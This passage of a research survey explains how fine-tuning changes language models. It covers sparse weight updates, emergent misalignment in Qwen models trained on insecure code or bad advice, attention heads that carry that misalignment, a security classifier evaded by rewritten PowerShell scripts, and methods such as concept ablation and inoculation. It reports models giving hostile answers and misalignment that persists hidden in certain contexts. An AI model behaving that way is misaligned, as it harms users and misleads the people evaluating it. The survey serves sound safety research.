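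The share of weights that change seems to depend largely on how familiar the training text is to the model. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written itself, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. With preference training on unfamiliar text, only about 7% stayed the same. A sparse update is therefore a sign that the model was already likely to produce something like the training text, but it doesn't show what the model learned.

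How many weights change also depends on the format they are stored in. Models usually run with weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights get a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but about 99% have the same BF16 value afterwards. Rounding erases changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004, while a typical step at their learning rate is about 0.000003.

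The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes can add up until they become visible. In one training run described in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), only 0.54% of the weights in the precise copy stayed the same after an update.

These figures are for single steps, so they don't show how much of the sparsity after a whole training run comes from rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) counts the changes over whole runs, using a rule designed for BF16. By this count, reinforcement learning leaves 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning typically leaves 0.6% to 18.8%. So the two kinds of training differ, but a percentage of unchanged weights means little without the number format and the counting rule.

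Two updates can also change many of the same weights but in different directions. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in their random seed, and about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the updates of two models trained with reinforcement learning are nearly orthogonal in every layer, which means their directions have almost nothing in common. As the calculation of side effects showed, the direction of an update matters as much as its location.

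### A tiny update with broad effects

Training can have effects that are hard to predict from the training data. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned to do one harmful thing, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful or hostile answers to questions about other subjects. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied how this effect depends on the size of the update.

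The two researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They then collected 800 of its answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Another language model classified which answers were both coherent and misaligned. The researchers judged 100 answers themselves and agreed with that model's classification every time.

The researchers' smallest adapters have rank 1, so each responds to a single pattern in a matrix's input and can change the output along only one direction. If these adapters cover every linear layer, as the rank-32 adapters do, they contain about 8.4 million numbers, less than 0.03% of the model.

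To see what training had changed, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the model's average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned ones. They call the result a *persona direction*. The last column of the table compares this direction with the average change that training made to the activations. A value of 1 would mean the activations moved exactly in the persona direction, while a random direction would give a value near 0.

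| Training | Misaligned answers | Movement in the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | not stated |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The smallest update caused the most misalignment. Knowing which weights changed can't explain this, because the adapters change the same matrices at every rank. The result is also the opposite of what we would expect if smaller updates did less damage.

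Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to add insecure coding as a separate skill. Training can reduce the loss with less capacity by strengthening a misaligned persona already in the model, which makes insecure code more likely but also makes other answers worse. With more capacity, training can produce insecure code without strengthening the persona.

Reading the weight update as a set of directions gives some evidence of what the model learned. At rank 32, the update for insecure code was 3.7 times as concentrated on the persona direction as a random update of the same size. The ratio was 1.7 for secure code and 1.4 for full fine-tuning on insecure code. This is a point in favour of small updates, since the low-rank change was easier to recognise than the full one.

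They also tested whether the direction causes the behaviour. Adding it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model with much stronger misalignment, removing the direction reduced the rate from 21% to 10%. The direction therefore contributes to the misalignment, but about half of the misalignment remained without it, so the functional account is incomplete.

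Their account has passed one small test of prediction. They measured how much the persona helps reduce the training loss on four harmful datasets, and ranking the datasets by this measure gave the same order as ranking them by the misalignment they caused. A random ordering would match one time in 24. The measurement uses the fine-tuned model, so it can't provide a warning before training starts.

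The effect of rank doesn't seem to be general. Drake and Eberstadt found no peak at rank 1 in the 7 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports the reverse in models that also process images, where misalignment rose steadily with rank. Full fine-tuning isn't safe either, since training the large Qwen model this way on bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned.

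### Five heads that carry the misalignment

Earlier studies had already found that different cases of emergent misalignment share some structure. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) describes how Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with low-rank adapters, using bad medical, financial and sports advice. Soligo and colleagues then found that separately fine-tuned models had similar misalignment directions, and they could suppress the misalignment across models. Their findings from one small update were therefore useful for others.

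Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also share components. They fine-tuned three copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on each kind of bad advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations in the misaligned direction. For each fine-tuned model, they selected the five heads out of 368 with the largest effect. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

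To test these heads, they had each fine-tuned model write answers with the outputs of its five heads replaced by those of the original model. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
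| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The selected heads matter far more than random ones, although the test used only nine prompts. The three shared heads also seem to have similar functions in each model. Haseeb and Tahir moved these heads' outputs between fine-tuned models, which restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the relative probability of two fixed answers.

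But they didn't find out which weight changes were responsible. A head's output can change because training changed its weights, or because earlier layers now give it different input, and replacing the output undoes both effects. Since the adapters covered all the attention and MLP matrices, a list of changed weights would have included practically every head in the model, so it wouldn't have singled out these five.

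### The same circuit with new failures

Fine-tuning can also introduce failures while the circuit stays in nearly the same place. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Foundation-Sec, a security model built on Llama 3.1 8B, with Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama. The models had to classify scripts in PowerShell, a language administrators use to control computers, as malicious or benign. Harmless scripts often contain suspicious commands too, so Fetterman compared 293 pairs of malicious and benign scripts that shared such commands.

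In Foundation-Sec, the decision depends heavily on four attention heads in one layer. Patching them removed about 81% of the average margin in favour of "malicious" and reversed the decision for 87 of the 293 pairs. Llama uses the same layer and the same head near the input, but relies on a broader mix of heads. Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited the circuit from Llama and that security training changed how the model uses it.

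On an ordinary test of 74 pairs, Foundation-Sec had 100% accuracy and Llama had 95.3%. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec had classified correctly, changing their appearance but not their behavior.

| Kind of rewrite | Scripts | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct substitutions | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Commands assembled as the script runs | 46 | 4 | 0 |
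| Changes between capital and small letters | 63 | 9 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 19 misses came from four groups of four scripts, and Foundation-Sec missed every rewrite in those groups. It therefore has specific weaknesses, but these numbers don't measure how often a real attacker would succeed.

For the missed scripts that Fetterman examined, the four heads still carried evidence that the script was malicious, but the MLPs up to that point in the model reversed the effect of that evidence on the decision. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit was still there would have found it working and might have concluded that the model was sound.

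Foundation-Sec's developers trained Llama's base model on security texts and then on instructions. Meta's version comes from the same base model but had its own instruction training. The comparison therefore doesn't show a single model before and after security training, and some of the difference in robustness may come from Meta's training.

Fetterman also proposes a warning sign that needs no rewritten scripts. The test replaces a suspicious command with a neutral average of all tokens and measures the change in the model's confidence that the script is malicious. That confidence should normally fall. For one family of commands, it rose in Foundation-Sec but fell in Llama. The test thus flagged this family before any scripts were rewritten, and Foundation-Sec then missed all four scripts in which Fetterman replaced the command with a shorter equivalent.

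This prediction could be checked on unseen inputs, and it was correct. However, the test gave no warning for another family of commands, which accounts for most of the other misses. The reasoning behind the test is also incomplete. If removing a command makes the model rate a script as more suspicious, one might expect the script to be easier to catch without it. Fetterman acknowledges that the warning sign alone doesn't explain the misses, and suggests that the rewrite also disrupts other evidence in the script. The test may therefore be useful for predicting misses, but the functional account doesn't yet explain why it works.

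### Reading what a model learned from its activations

Some researchers try to find out what a model learned without asking which weights changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare the activations of a model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning data.
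2. They subtract the old activations from the new ones in the middle layer and average the differences at each of the first five tokens.
3. They insert an average difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and record which words come out.
4. They also add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests, and read what it writes.

The difference can contain information about the training even though the texts are unrelated to it. A model trained to promote risky investments produced words such as "stocks" and "options" in step 3. In step 4, the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, and it wrote about high-growth stocks.

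They tested the method on 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or giving bad advice. The language model GPT-5 received the results of steps 3 and 4 and had to identify what each model had been trained for. It could also send five prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning. For comparison, another GPT-5 agent could send 50 prompts to the models but received no activation results. A separate language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

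| Information | Found the broad purpose | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

This comparison includes a baseline attempt to explain the same model without looking inside it, which most work on circuit-restricted training lacks. The agent clearly learned something from the activations that it did not learn from talking to the model.

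However, the agent mostly recovered the topic of the training data, which the person who fine-tuned the model normally knows already. That person needs to know what else the model learned. The six models with emergent misalignment come closest to testing this, and without any prompts, the agent reliably noticed harmful training data or strange behaviour in only three. Minder and colleagues also graded descriptions of the training, not predictions about new inputs.

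The method works best on models whose training data all concern one subject. Minder and colleagues think that such training teaches a model to represent the subject constantly in its activations, because this always helps it predict the training text. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of the three models they tested got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the difference came from overfitting.

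Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. When half the data was ordinary text, no agent could reliably identify even the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. Tuning a model for general conversation left few traces or none. A model fine-tuned on varied data might therefore learn just as much but show far weaker traces. But circuit-restricted fine-tuning usually has a narrow purpose, so researchers could easily apply the method to it and check whether a mask makes the traces weaker or just different.

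### Blocking a concept instead of freezing weights

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to control what a model learns without limiting which weights change. The researcher first finds a direction in the model's activations that stands for an unwanted concept. During training, the program removes this direction from each activation $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

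where $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. For example, if $h$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Training can't reduce the loss by strengthening a concept that the program keeps deleting, so it has to find another way to fit the examples. When training is over, the researcher switches the ablation off and uses the model normally.

Unlike a circuit mask, concept ablation directly targets what the model learns. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. But someone has to recognise the unwanted concept before training, which requires functional knowledge that a list of changed weights doesn't provide.

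*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to find the concept's direction in the LoRA update itself, without labels. The method then changes the gradients but not the activations, so the model can still use the concept where it is legitimate. It uses the weight changes to identify what the model learned, as someone who trains only a circuit would need to do, but it relies on the direction of the update rather than on which weights changed.

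Minder and colleagues, with Casademunt's help, tried concept ablation on their own models and found it of limited use for removing the traces of narrow training. This suggests that deleting chosen directions leaves in place much of what training adds. The result doesn't contradict the method's earlier success against misalignment, because these traces aren't the same as misalignment.

Interfering with the right direction can even increase the behavior it was meant to reduce. Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the persona direction, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering in random directions didn't raise the rate, and the result held for three random seeds. They think removing the persona helps when it is a shortcut to some other skill, such as insecure coding, but not when it is only one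 part of how the model learns openly harmful advice. If they are right, a researcher needs to know both which direction represents a concept and what role that concept plays in training.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related method. It selects a small set of internal features that control misalignment and discourages training from strengthening them. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at its intended task. But the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. Since a model can have several circuits for one task, blocking the features researchers have identified may only delay the behaviour.

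A low rate of misalignment after such a treatment can also be misleading. Researchers using *inoculation* add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns less about behaving badly unasked. Drake and Eberstadt found that this reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that common treatments, including inoculation, can leave the behaviour in place and tie it to particular contexts. When the evaluation prompt contained the same instruction as the training prompts, an inoculated model could behave worse than an untreated one, which a test without that instruction would have missed.
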